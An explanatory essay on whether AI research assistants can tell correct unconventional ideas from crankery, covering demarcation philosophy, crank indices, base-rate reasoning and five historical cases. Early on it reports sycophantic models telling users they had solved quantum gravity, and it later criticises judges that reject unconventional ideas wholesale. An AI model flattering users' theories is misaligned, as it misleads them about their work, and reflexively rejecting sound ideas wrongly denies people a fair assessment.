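# Can AI research assistants tell correct unconventional ideas from crankery?

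## What separates an unconventional idea from crankery?

An AI research assistant is a large language model, alone or with tools such as web search, that people use to assess, improve or carry out research ideas. Working scientists use these models, and so do amateurs with no university post or colleagues to ask. One such amateur might be a retired engineer who has found a formula for the fine structure constant, the number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant very precisely, but no accepted theory predicts its value. The engineer's formula matches the measured value to eight digits. He has built a forty-page theory of the vacuum around the formula, and he pastes it all into a chat window and asks whether the theory is right.

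The model may well be able to follow the mathematics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. In preliminary results from September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of them; by the time the full set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. Judging a whole new theory is a different task, and a model can fail at it in two ways. The first is false approval, where it calls a wrong or unsound idea good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who heard "you've solved it" about quantum gravity and other famous problems. One likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The second is false rejection, where the model calls a correct or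 sound idea bad, perhaps only because the idea departs from the consensus. The engineer would probably never learn of this mistake.

To judge the engineer's theory well, the model has to distinguish unconventionality, error and crankery, which people often confuse. An idea is unconventional if most specialists in its field would, at the time, call it wrong or not worth pursuing. Whether it is wrong depends on the facts, not on the specialists' opinion. Crankery is persistent advocacy of a claim in a way that shields it from correction, so it depends on how someone holds the claim.

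The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025) compares a palaeontologist who mistakes an Early Jurassic dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will go through her colleagues' arguments in detail and probably give way if they are strong, whereas the creationist can fall back on evasions built into the doctrine. A second comparison in the entry suggests that carelessness alone does not make work pseudoscience. A biochemist and her colleague are equally careless, but she reads each of her experiments as proof that a certain protein helps muscles contract, against the view of everyone else in the field, while he or she works on many topics and has no pet theory. Most people would call the colleague a bad scientist and reserve the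 word "pseudoscience" for the biochemist's work.

Ideas can be conventional or unconventional, true or false, and defended by cranks or by careful people, in any combination. Continental drift and cold fusion were both unconventional, but continental drift was right in its main claim and cold fusion failed its tests. Somebody can defend a textbook truth in a crank's manner, and a crank can find something true. Crankery still counts against a claim, because criticism is how errors get removed, and a claim that its owner has protected from criticism for twenty years probably still has its original errors. This makes the claim unlikely but doesn't prove it false.

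### The demarcation problem

A test that separates unconventional ideas from crankery without a specialist's help would be convenient. Philosophers looked for one through much of the twentieth century as part of the demarcation problem, the question of how to tell science from pseudoscience.

The best-known answer is Karl Popper's, that a scientific theory must be one that some possible observation could count against. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, a selection from his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced his interest in the question to Vienna in 1919, when he was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children. He described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold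 experience". Popper replied that the experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that no behaviour could have counted against the theory. It could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one by saying that he feels inferior and needs to prove his daring.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Almost nobody without the theory would have expected this, and a photograph could have shown that it was false. This contrast led Popper to a criterion he called falsifiability: a theory is scientific if some conceivable observation would refute it. Confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions. He added that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by making up an extra assumption, but that doing so lowers its scientific status.

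The criterion already counts somewhat against the engineer's theory. A formula that reproduces a number he knew beforehand doesn't put the theory at risk of being proved wrong, and with enough constants and patience one can reproduce almost any number. A useful question for him is what his theory predicts that nobody has measured yet.

Falsifiability, though, is too permissive a test for separating science from crankery. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, pointed out that it counts every crank as a scientist if he is willing to name an observation that would change his mind. His long list of examples includes flat-Earthers, circle squarers, builders of perpetual motion machines and astrologers. Most of their doctrines have been tested and have failed, which by Popper's criterion confirms that they were scientific. Laudan argued that testability concerns what a statement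 means and has no bearing on whether anyone should believe it.

Laudan did not expect anyone to find a better criterion. In his view, it would have to agree with how people already sort the clear cases, show that science rests on better evidence than its rivals, and be precise enough to apply. It would also have to state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition alone could show that astrology isn't a science but not that physics is one, and a sufficient condition alone could show only that physics is. Laudan considered several candidates (being well tested, making progress, predicting surprises, building cumulatively on earlier theories) and found that each leaves out some accepted science or admits something that nobody calls science. For example, plenty of respectable science is speculative, and the claim that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint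 is very well supported but belongs to carpentry. So he proposed dropping the word "pseudo-science" and asking whether each claim is well founded.

An older objection is that falsifiability also fails in the other direction, because scientists do not, and should not, abandon a good theory at the first contrary observation. *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci's 2013 reply to Laudan, gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept the mechanics, looked for another cause and found Neptune. Formally, this was the kind of rescue Popper distrusted, but the extra assumption, an unseen planet, could itself have failed a test.

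Pigliucci proposes keeping the distinction between science and pseudoscience but giving up on necessary and sufficient conditions for it. He treats science as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, like "game", a word people use without trouble even though no single feature is common to all games. He grades fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics scores high on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but almost no contact with new evidence. Astrology is at the bottom of both because it fails controlled tests and contradicts well-established physics. This blurs the line between science and pseudoscience, but he thinks that is no reason to deny that the line exists.

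Pigliucci's approach seems right for astrology and particle physics, which have long records to judge, but it helps less with a new paper. A brand-new idea has no empirical support of its own yet, whether it is correct or nonsense, so the scale Pigliucci relies on most rates both the same. That leaves theoretical soundness, which only someone who knows the subject can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about the word "demarcation", since anyone can see which side of a marked border something is on, but claims about the physics of the vacuum have no such markers.

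Other philosophers locate the fault in the person rather than the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes several such approaches that appeared after Laudan, including one based on virtue epistemology, which evaluates the intellectual habits of whoever holds a belief. Popper came close to this view when he told critics that a doctrine loses its scientific status once its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, which resembles the definition of crankery above. Laudan objected that willingness to change one's mind is commendable but has no clear bearing on whether the belief is well founded. The two positions are compatible if crankery is evidence about whether a belief is true but doesn't settle the question.

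### The signs people use instead

Scientists with a full inbox do not wait for philosophers to agree. They go by signs, and the signs measure quite different things.

One early list comes from a 1953 talk by Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who worked at General Electric, whose laboratories printed it as *Pathological Science* (1968). His main example is an experiment at Columbia University by Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, who believed that electrons attached to passing alpha particles (helium nuclei) at certain exact voltages, and that the effect vanished if the voltage changed by a hundredth of a volt. Barnes detected it by sitting in the dark and counting faint flashes on a screen. Langmuir visited in 1929 and whispered to an assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. From then on, the counts had nothing to do with the voltage. Langmuir told Barnes that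 he had never measured anything, and Barnes immediately answered that the tube must be gassy. Davis presented the results to the National Academy of Sciences anyway, and about two years later the pair published a short note conceding that they could not reproduce them.

Langmuir drew six symptoms from this and similar episodes. The effect hardly depends on the strength of its supposed cause and remains barely detectable. Its discoverers claim great accuracy, offer fantastic theories contrary to experience, and meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot. Support rises to about half of those involved and then fades to nothing.

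Most of these signs describe data, and only the excuses concern how people behave. Langmuir insisted that the people concerned were honest, and they held good posts, so his list catches problems that a check on credentials would miss. But it also flags some real effects, such as gravitational waves, which are at the limit of detectability. The fading of support becomes visible too late to be useful. A bad case can also lack one of the signs. Fred Allison once correctly identified a whole set of secretly labelled solutions with his magneto-optical method, but the method also "discovered" several chemical elements that were not there, and it came to nothing. Half of the list does not apply to a purely theoretical proposal like the engineer's.

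The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote the list that most physicists know. An early version circulated on online forums in the early 1990s, and NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) reprinted it with a tentative attribution to him. Baez's *The Crackpot Index* (1998) starts every contribution to physics at minus 5 points. It adds 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 5 for each such statement that the author sticks to despite careful correction, 5 for each word in capitals, 10 for comparing oneself favourably to Einstein, and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo and claiming to be pursued by a modern Inquisition. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

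Baez's index is a joke, but people use it, and its weights show what it measures. A paper with five false statements and no other faults scores zero, while one mention of Galileo adds as many points as forty false statements. The philosopher and logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased to notice that outright inconsistency adds only 3 points. Apart from the item on predictions and a few on evidence, Baez was scoring an author's grievance, grandiosity and refusal to accept correction. The index therefore detects crankery fairly well but error poorly, since a courteous author with a hopeless theory passes and a correct one with a persecution complex fails.

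*The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, which Chris Caldwell adapted from Baez's index for a mailing list on prime numbers, added credits for evidence of reasonableness, such as 5 points off for each refereed publication in a closely related area. This credit partly measures competence and partly social position, which are easy to confuse. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) reports on an author who was criticized for lacking credentials. One reader objected in the comments that Einstein published his great papers of 1905 before he formally had a doctorate. Baez's index adds 10 points for that comparison, although the reader was careful to say that the composer was no new Einstein. His objection still holds, because lacking a degree doesn't make a derivation wrong.

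A person's choice of whom to send an idea to can also be a sign of crankery. After Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who is now a science journalist, wrote about using AI on a serious physics problem, readers began to send him breakthroughs of their own. He responded in October 2026 on the blog 4gravitons with *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*. He argues that physicists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can evaluate any given good idea. Those people are easy to find because they write the papers on the subject, and anyone with a real interest in it will have read the papers and will know their names. Someone who writes instead to a journalist who has left the field has probably not read the papers, and is therefore more likely to have convinced himself of nonsense.

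This measures knowledge of the literature, which is more closely connected to being right than spelling or a job title is. An outsider who doesn't know the existing results cannot know which obvious objections the idea has to survive. Still, the inference has several steps, and each can fail. For example, a person may have read everything and had no reply from the five people who matter. The inference also does not transfer directly to an AI research assistant, because everybody consults models, so doing so is not evidence about the person. The model would have to test for knowledge of the literature in another way, for instance by asking the engineer which earlier attempts to derive the constant he knows and where they went wrong.

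### Fluent prose and the signs that rest on style

Several of these signs worked because good scientific prose was hard to produce. Anyone who could write a paper in the right style had usually spent years among people who wrote such papers. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that citizens take fluency as a mark of technical expertise because they have few others to go by. Specialists also learn what not to read through long contact with colleagues, so they can dismiss fringe papers without much agonising. They need this skill because style was never a perfect filter. Many papers on viXra, an online repository for work outside the mainstream, come from qualified scientists who write in the standard form.

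Anyone can now use a language model to put a theory in that form. The model will correct "Einstien", remove the capitals, cut the paragraph about the Inquisition and add a section on limitations. In a minute, these edits lower the engineer's score on Baez's index by perhaps a hundred points without changing whether the theory is correct.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that AI help has already changed what a paper's prose reveals about its quality. They examined preprints on three large servers up to June 2024, used word statistics to estimate which abstracts had AI help, and scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a better chance of peer-reviewed publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted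 papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication reflects reviewers' judgement, not whether a paper is correct. The reversal may not last, because the models of early 2024 wrote in a more recognisable way than current ones, but complex writing probably won't regain its old value as a sign of quality.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that looking convincing was evidence of being true only while the two were correlated, and that generative AI breaks the correlation. It cites an early experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to fall back on pedigree and institution, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI writing help was supposed to benefit. Von Hippel's sign can also be faked, since a model can name the right five experts in seconds,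 though it is harder to fake answering an expert's follow-up questions without help.

### Two errors and a base rate

If a judge (a person or a model) has to evaluate ideas by their content, how accurate the judge must be depends on the base rate, the share of submitted ideas that are correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of 1,000 unconventional proposals are correct, and that the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. On average, the judge would approve 4.5 correct proposals and 99.5 wrong ones, so only about 4% of the approved proposals would be correct. If the judge approved only 1% of the wrong proposals and still approved 90% of the correct ones, that share would rise to about 31%.

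| Judge (invented figures) | Correct ideas approved, of 5 | Wrong ideas approved, of 995 | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of correct, 10% of wrong | 4.5 | 99.5 | about 4% |
| Approves 90% of correct, 1% of wrong | 4.5 | 9.95 | about 31% |
| Approves 50% of correct, 1% of wrong | 2.5 | 9.95 | about 20% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | no approvals |

Bayes' rule is simplest to apply in odds. Before the verdict, the odds that a proposal is correct are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. An approval multiplies those odds by the ratio of the approval rate for correct proposals to the rate for wrong ones. If the rates are 90% and 10%, the ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 199. If they are 90% and 1%, the ratio is 90 and the odds become 90 to 199. Similarly, each sign of crankery multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it accompanies correct ideas to how often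 it accompanies wrong ones. When every submission has the same polished prose, the ratio for polish is 1 and the odds don't change.

The judge's discrimination improves from the first row of the table to the second. Discrimination is how well a judge's ratings separate good ideas from bad ones, whatever the threshold, which is the rating above which an idea gets approval. A judge who cannot discriminate any better can still become stricter by raising the threshold, but this rejects some correct ideas too. In the third row, the judge reaches the same 1% of false approvals by raising the threshold, and loses half of the correct ideas.

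The last row of the table matters when somebody reports that a model is good at spotting bad science. The judge in that row rejects everything and is right 995 times out of 1,000. No judge in the table has a better overall record, yet this one misses all 5 correct ideas. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and an evaluation has to count false approvals and false rejections separately, then weigh the harm each does. After a false approval, the engineer may lose some years and some savings. A false rejection of one of the 5 correct ideas could do other people much more harm, or none if someone else has the same idea a year later.

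The base rate also differs between groups of proposals. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals were correct, about 32% of the approvals by the judge in the first row would be right, even though the judge had not improved. A model should therefore arguably start from different odds for professors than for the engineer, which is a reasonable argument for considering social position. That argument justifies different starting odds, but not relying on them alone when the model can check the derivation.

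## Which rejected ideas turned out to be right, and which did not?

Specialists have rejected correct ideas, sometimes for decades, as well as a great many wrong ones. Experts laughed at Alfred Wegener for proposing that continents move, and he was right. People with unconventional ideas like to cite him, and the retired engineer could do so with some force when a model rejects his formula. The five episodes below left good records of what people knew at the time. Three of the ideas turned out to be right and two did not, and in all five the critics had at least one sound objection.

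### Continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that today's continents are pieces of one landmass that broke up and drifted apart, and he argued the case in a book three years later. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, that rock formations and fossils match on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and that ancient ice sheets left traces in places that are now hot. Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had crossed the oceans and then sunk.

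According to Trefil's account for the American Physical Society, Germans debated Wegener's book widely, contrary to the popular story that scientists ignored him. Theoretical geophysicists there tended to support it and hard-rock geologists to oppose it. The reception in Britain and the United States was much worse. Discover's *Continental Drift* quotes the president of the American Philosophical Society, who called the theory "utter, damned rot", and the British geologist Philip Lake, who said Wegener "is advocating a cause and is blind to every fact" against it. Lake was accusing Wegener of something very close to crankery. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) quotes the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin, who passed on a colleague's remark that to believe Wegener, "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

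The critics were right about the forces. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation or the tidal pull of the sun and moon moved the continents, and *Wegener Continental Drift* notes that both forces are orders of magnitude too weak. He also overestimated the speed of drift, because he trusted longitude measurements that put Greenland's movement at many metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres at most. But the weakness of the forces only undermined his explanation of why continents move. Geologists had accepted that ice ages happened long before anyone could explain them, and they could have treated drift in the same way.

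Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the common textbook claim that geologists rejected continental drift because it had no mechanism. By the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, slow convection currents under the crust, but it made little difference to the theory's reception. Oreskes also rejects the idea that geologists were not ready for the theory. The older theory, that mountains form as the Earth cools and shrinks, was losing support because radioactivity supplies heat. Sunken land bridges conflicted with isostasy, the principle that light continental rock floats on denser rock and so cannot sink.

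Historians disagree about why American geologists rejected continental drift. Pellegrini (2019) describes several explanations, including American chauvinism and Oreskes's view that American geologists had different standards of practice from Europeans. Many accounts treat a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York as decisive. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that the meeting mattered far less than the collection of papers that followed in 1928, and that a few leading geologists then secured the theory's rejection with coordinated articles in 1932. He also argues that the 1928 papers were not strong enough to justify rejecting every version of the idea that continents move.

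Evidence from new instruments changed geologists' minds. In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks indicated that continents had shifted relative to one another. In the 1960s, surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which made sense if new sea floor forms there and spreads outward. Most geologists had accepted plate tectonics by about 1968, more than fifty years after Wegener's proposal and almost forty after his death. That year Chester Longwell, an American geologist who had been in the debate since the 1920s, conceded that drift's supporters may have been right, but mostly for "the wrong reasons" (quoted in The Mountain Mystery). His criticism was fair for the forces they had proposed to move the continents, but hardly for their fossil evidence.

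### Quasicrystals

In April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, put a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese under an electron microscope. The electrons produced a pattern of sharp spots, which normally means that the atoms form a crystal. In an ordinary crystal, one block of atoms repeats at regular intervals in every direction. Such blocks can have twofold, threefold, fourfold or sixfold symmetry but not fivefold, for much the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor without gaps. Shechtman's pattern had fivefold symmetry. Shechtman, Blech, Gratias and colleagues (1984) reported spots as sharp as a crystal's that did not fit any repeating lattice.

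The obvious objection was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals can grow together like slices of a pie and produce a symmetry that none of them has alone. John Cahn, a senior scientist at the Bureau who later joined Shechtman as a co-author, told Physics Today in 1985 that twinning had been his first thought as well. It was a reasonable explanation, but according to Academia Europaea's *Dan Shechtman*, earlier researchers had seen quasicrystals and mistakenly classified them as twins or unidentified phases.

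Shechtman tested the objection that the grain was a set of twins. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* explains how he made images showing which part of the sample produced each spot. With twins, different spots would have come from different slices, but every spot came from the same grain. He also narrowed the beam to an area 20 nanometres across, too small to contain several twins, and still got the forbidden pattern.

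In a well-known story, the head of Shechtman's research group told him to "go back and read the ..." and then asked him to leave the team for bringing disgrace on it. The New Economy's *Stigma of the Nobel Prize* makes clear that the story comes from Shechtman's own recollections, which he gave to *Haaretz* in 2011, almost thirty years later. The story may well be accurate, but the impression that he was isolated for a long time is less accurate. His paper appeared two and a half years after the observation, with established co-authors, and other groups soon made similar materials.

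The most famous opponent was Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, one of them for work on chemical bonds. In 1985 he argued in *Nature* that twinned cubic crystals with a very large repeating block could explain the pattern. Shechtman and two co-authors replied the next year in a note titled *Pauling's model not universally accepted*. Pauling kept proposing twinned structures as new data came in, and he had not given up when he died in 1994. By then researchers had grown quasicrystals large enough for detailed X-ray study, and the International Union of Crystallography had changed its definition of a crystal in 1992 to include them. Most specialists had accepted quasicrystals within about five years of Shechtman's original paper. If anyone in this episode shielded a belief from correction, it was arguably Pauling, who was defending the textbook view.

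### Bacteria and ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed corkscrew-shaped bacteria in tissue from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him. They came to believe that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes gastritis and peptic ulcers (open sores in the stomach or the first part of the small intestine), and that antibiotics could therefore cure both. Doctors at the time blamed acid and stress, and most thought bacteria could not live in the stomach.

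Guts UK's *The Doctor who Infected Himself to Solve a Medical Mystery* (2019) dates the main early study, of 100 patients, to 1982. Marshall recalls in The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize* that 12 of the 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium. He checked the thirteenth patient's records and found that a biopsy from a year earlier had shown it too. Later studies around the world found it in about 92% of patients with duodenal ulcers.

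The belief that the stomach is sterile was wrong. A better objection was that the study showed an association but not a cause, since bacteria might settle in tissue that something else had already damaged. Critics could also point out that most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer. The Australian society of gastroenterologists turned the study down, as *Delayed Gratification* recounts, but *The Lancet* published it in 1984.

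The accepted theory of ulcers was also hard to refute. Shaw points out that doctors expected ulcers to come back, so a treatment's failure to cure a patient seemed to confirm what they already believed. Adler could likewise explain every patient with his theory. Shaw also notes that researchers had studied stomach bacteria and their possible role in ulcers for more than a century before Marshall did.

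In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*, Marshall had a technician scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth, and drank it. He developed gastritis, not an ulcer, but many retellings exaggerate the result. Kao (2000), for example, writes in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* that he documented "the formation of his stomach ulcers". The experiment answered part of the objection about causes, because the inflammation came after the bacteria, but it involved one person and no control, and it left the link to ulcers unproven.

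Trials closed most of that gap by showing that ulcers almost stopped recurring when doctors cleared the bacterium. According to The Clinical Times, mainstream guidelines adopted testing and treatment in the early 1990s, eight to ten years after the *Lancet* paper. The delay was bad for people with ulcers, but it was not obviously unreasonable given the evidence, since trials of recurrence take time. Measuring the resistance up to the 2005 Nobel prize makes it look about twice as long as it was.

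### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a distinguished physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after Nancy. Physicists had found X-rays and several other kinds of radiation in the previous ten years, so his claim was less outlandish than it sounds. Almost everything seemed to give off N-rays, with odd exceptions such as green wood and metal soaked in ether. Observers detected them in a dark room by watching a faint spark or phosphorescent thread brighten slightly.

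Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers supporting n-rays in less than a year, and notes that the other laboratories whose researchers came to believe in the rays were mostly in France. Critics correctly objected that skilled physicists elsewhere, among them Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, could see nothing, and that the only detector was the human eye at the limit of its vision.

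Robert Wood, an American physicist, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described several blind tests in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in full. In one, he asked the experimenters to call out when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They reported changes while his hand was still, and their reports bore no relation to its movements. He then turned the apparatus's prism to the left or right and asked which way it faced, and they were wrong all three times. He also replaced a steel file, which supposedly gave off the rays, with a piece of wood of the same size, and the observer still saw the effect. The letter mentions the removal of the prism only briefly, although in the usual telling Wood took it out secretly, the French went on seeing the rays, and that ended the matter.

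Each failure was blamed on Wood's eyes not being sensitive enough or on the observers being tired. When he doubted that a beam 3 millimetres wide could show detail finer than a tenth of a millimetre, he was told that this was one of the rays' astonishing properties. Langmuir described a very similar scene at Columbia.

Wood also criticized the photographs, which seemed to remove the need to rely on an observer's eyesight. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by about 25% from moment to moment. The person who moved the plate by hand every five seconds also knew which exposure was supposed to come out brighter. Wood suggested a better test using two identical sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other containing dry paper. One person would swap the screens and record which was in place, while another exposed the plates without knowing.

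Support for N-rays collapsed, and in the following years the French Academy heard only one more report confirming them. Physicists had taken up and abandoned the idea in about a year and a half. A second legend holds that the exposure of his error drove Blondlot mad and killed him. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Blondlot and N-rays* cites research by Robert Lagemann that contradicts this: Blondlot kept his chair for about six more years, revised his textbooks in retirement and died in 1930 at 81. He still believed in N-rays in 1926.

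### Cold fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so fusion normally takes temperatures of millions of degrees. In *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, Fleischmann and Pons (1989) claimed to have achieved it in a laboratory cell at about room temperature. They ran a current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could supply.

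Martin Fleischmann was an eminent electrochemist. He and a fellow chemist went public with unusual haste. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the University of Utah wanted to establish priority over a rival group, and the two chemists broke an apparent agreement to publish at the same time as that group.

The physicists' main objection was that fusion producing the claimed heat should also have produced a lethal number of neutrons. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, lists what two deuterium nuclei can produce when they fuse. Two outcomes are about equally common. One yields helium-3, a neutron and 3.27 million electronvolts of energy, and the other yields tritium, a proton and 4.03 million. A third, which yields helium-4 and a gamma ray, is very rare. An average reaction therefore releases about 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. To produce one watt of heat,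 a cell would need about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, and half of them would emit a neutron. That is more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the cell, yet Fleischmann and Pons were alive. They suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. This answered the objection, but it meant that fusion had to occur both at room temperature and without its usual products.

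Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment. Sandia, a US national laboratory, ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to the *ERAB Summary DOE Labs* (1989). Its neutron detectors did give false positives, which helps explain why other groups had announced neutrons. Some results were harder to dismiss. In one set of runs, five of six cells with a thick palladium rod gave extra heat while similar cells with ordinary water did not, though the experimenters were still looking for errors.

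In July 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported that a US Energy Department panel had called the evidence for cold fusion "not persuasive" in a draft report. The panel's final report in November recommended against special funding or research centres but, as Scientific American notes, left room for further work through normal channels. Most physicists had made up their minds within eight months. A second government review in 2004 reached a similar conclusion.

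Supporters replied that failed experiments had not packed enough deuterium into the palladium. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* describes work from the 1990s in which extra heat appeared only above a certain loading. This explanation is better than blaming tired eyes, because other people can measure the loading. But it was hard to keep the metal at that loading long enough for a reliable measurement, so supporters could usually say that the conditions had not been right.

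In 2015 Google began funding a group from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019), Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues reported that the programme had found no evidence of the effect, but that nobody had yet explored the relevant conditions thoroughly enough to rule it out.

In 2025, some of the same researchers published another paper in *Nature* that doesn't vindicate cold fusion, though it is easy to misread that way. Their bench-top device fires high-energy deuterium ions into palladium. When the team also loaded the metal with deuterium electrochemically from the other side, the fusion rate rose by an average of 15% (University of British Columbia, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025). The team measured neutrons, not heat. The device uses far more energy than it produces (Physics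 World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025), with about a billionth of a watt out for 15 watts in (Nature Asia, 2025).

The accelerator supplies the energy that Fleischmann and Pons said they could do without, so the result adds no support for their 1989 claim. Ball, in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, calls the team "vindicated", and he is right about its own modest expectation that hydrogen in palladium would be worth studying.

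### Would the signs have sorted them?

Each of the practical signs of crankery can be checked against all five cases. The table adds a last row for repetition by critics.

| Sign | Drift | Quasicrystals | Ulcers | N-rays | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author from outside the field | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Conflict with accepted theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Effect barely detectable | Yes | No | No | Yes | Neutrons yes, heat no |
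| No workable mechanism | Yes | At first | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Excuses after failed tests | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author never gave up the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critics could repeat the result | Nobody could try | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Credentials are a poor guide to which of these ideas were right. Blondlot was an established physicist working on radiation, whereas Wegener was a meteorologist writing about geology and Marshall was still in training. Someone judging by credentials would have accepted N-rays and rejected continental drift. Conflict with accepted theory is nearly useless as a test here, since most of these ideas were unconventional because they conflicted with it. Persistence does not help either, because all five groups persisted, though it now looks admirable in the three that were right.

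A barely detectable effect is a better sign of error. It counts against N-rays and not against quasicrystals or the bacterial theory of ulcers, but it also counts against continental drift, because nobody in the 1920s could measure continents moving by centimetres. Making excuses for contrary evidence is the best sign. It gives the right answer in four cases, and Wegener's is disputed. But excuses appear only after somebody has run a test that the idea could fail, and Blondlot had little to excuse before Wood visited his laboratory.

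Knowing how each case ended can also bias how one fills in such a table. Blondlot's appeal to tired eyes is recorded as an excuse, while Marshall's search through the old records of the one patient who did not fit his theory is recorded as diligence, although he too was trying to explain away an unwelcome result. The real difference is that Marshall's search could have failed. If the old biopsy had been negative, the patient would have remained an exception. A judge in 1983 could have seen that difference, but only by examining the details of the case.

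Repetition by other people was a better guide than any of the signs, but it had to be the right kind of repetition. Thirty papers in a year reported confirming N-rays, far more support than Marshall and Warren had at the same stage, so counting favourable papers in early 1904 would have misled a judge. Cold fusion had reported confirmations too. Results held up when the observers did not know what they were supposed to see, or ran a proper control alongside, and when some of them expected the effect to fail.

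The other qualification concerns continental drift, which no laboratory could test by repeating an experiment. Its supporters had to wait decades for a different kind of evidence. A fair verdict in 1926 would have been that the proposed forces were wrong, that the matching fossils and rocks still needed an explanation, and that the question was open. Some geologists said roughly this. Longwell himself wrote that year that the hypothesis promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas", as Oreskes reports.

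### The rejected ideas that nobody lists

Three of these five ideas turned out to be right, but that proportion doesn't show how often rejected ideas are right, because these cases became famous for how they ended. Most rejected ideas that were wrong have been forgotten. N-rays and cold fusion are exceptions, which people remember because so many scientists believed in them for a while.

The scholarly literature on resistance has a similar slant. Bernard Barber, a sociologist at Columbia University, began this literature in 1961 with *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*. He observed that historians had written much about religious and ideological opposition to science but very little about opposition from scientists. He traced scientists' resistance to sources including attachment to existing theories and methods, the low standing of some discoverers, and rivalry between schools.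 In one of his examples, a committee received a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh without his name on it, took it for the work of a crank, and rejected it. The committee found merit in the paper after learning who had written it.

Barber warned that his examples did not show that scientists resist discoveries more often than they accept them, or that scientists are less open-minded than other people. Later writers who used the examples have not always repeated this warning.

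In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), the physicist Juan Miguel Campanario drew on Nobel lectures, autobiographies and similar accounts. He found 19 future laureates who met scepticism from other scientists about the work that later won the prize, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees over it. Using authors' commentaries on their own highly cited papers, he had earlier found that journals at first rejected some of the most cited papers.

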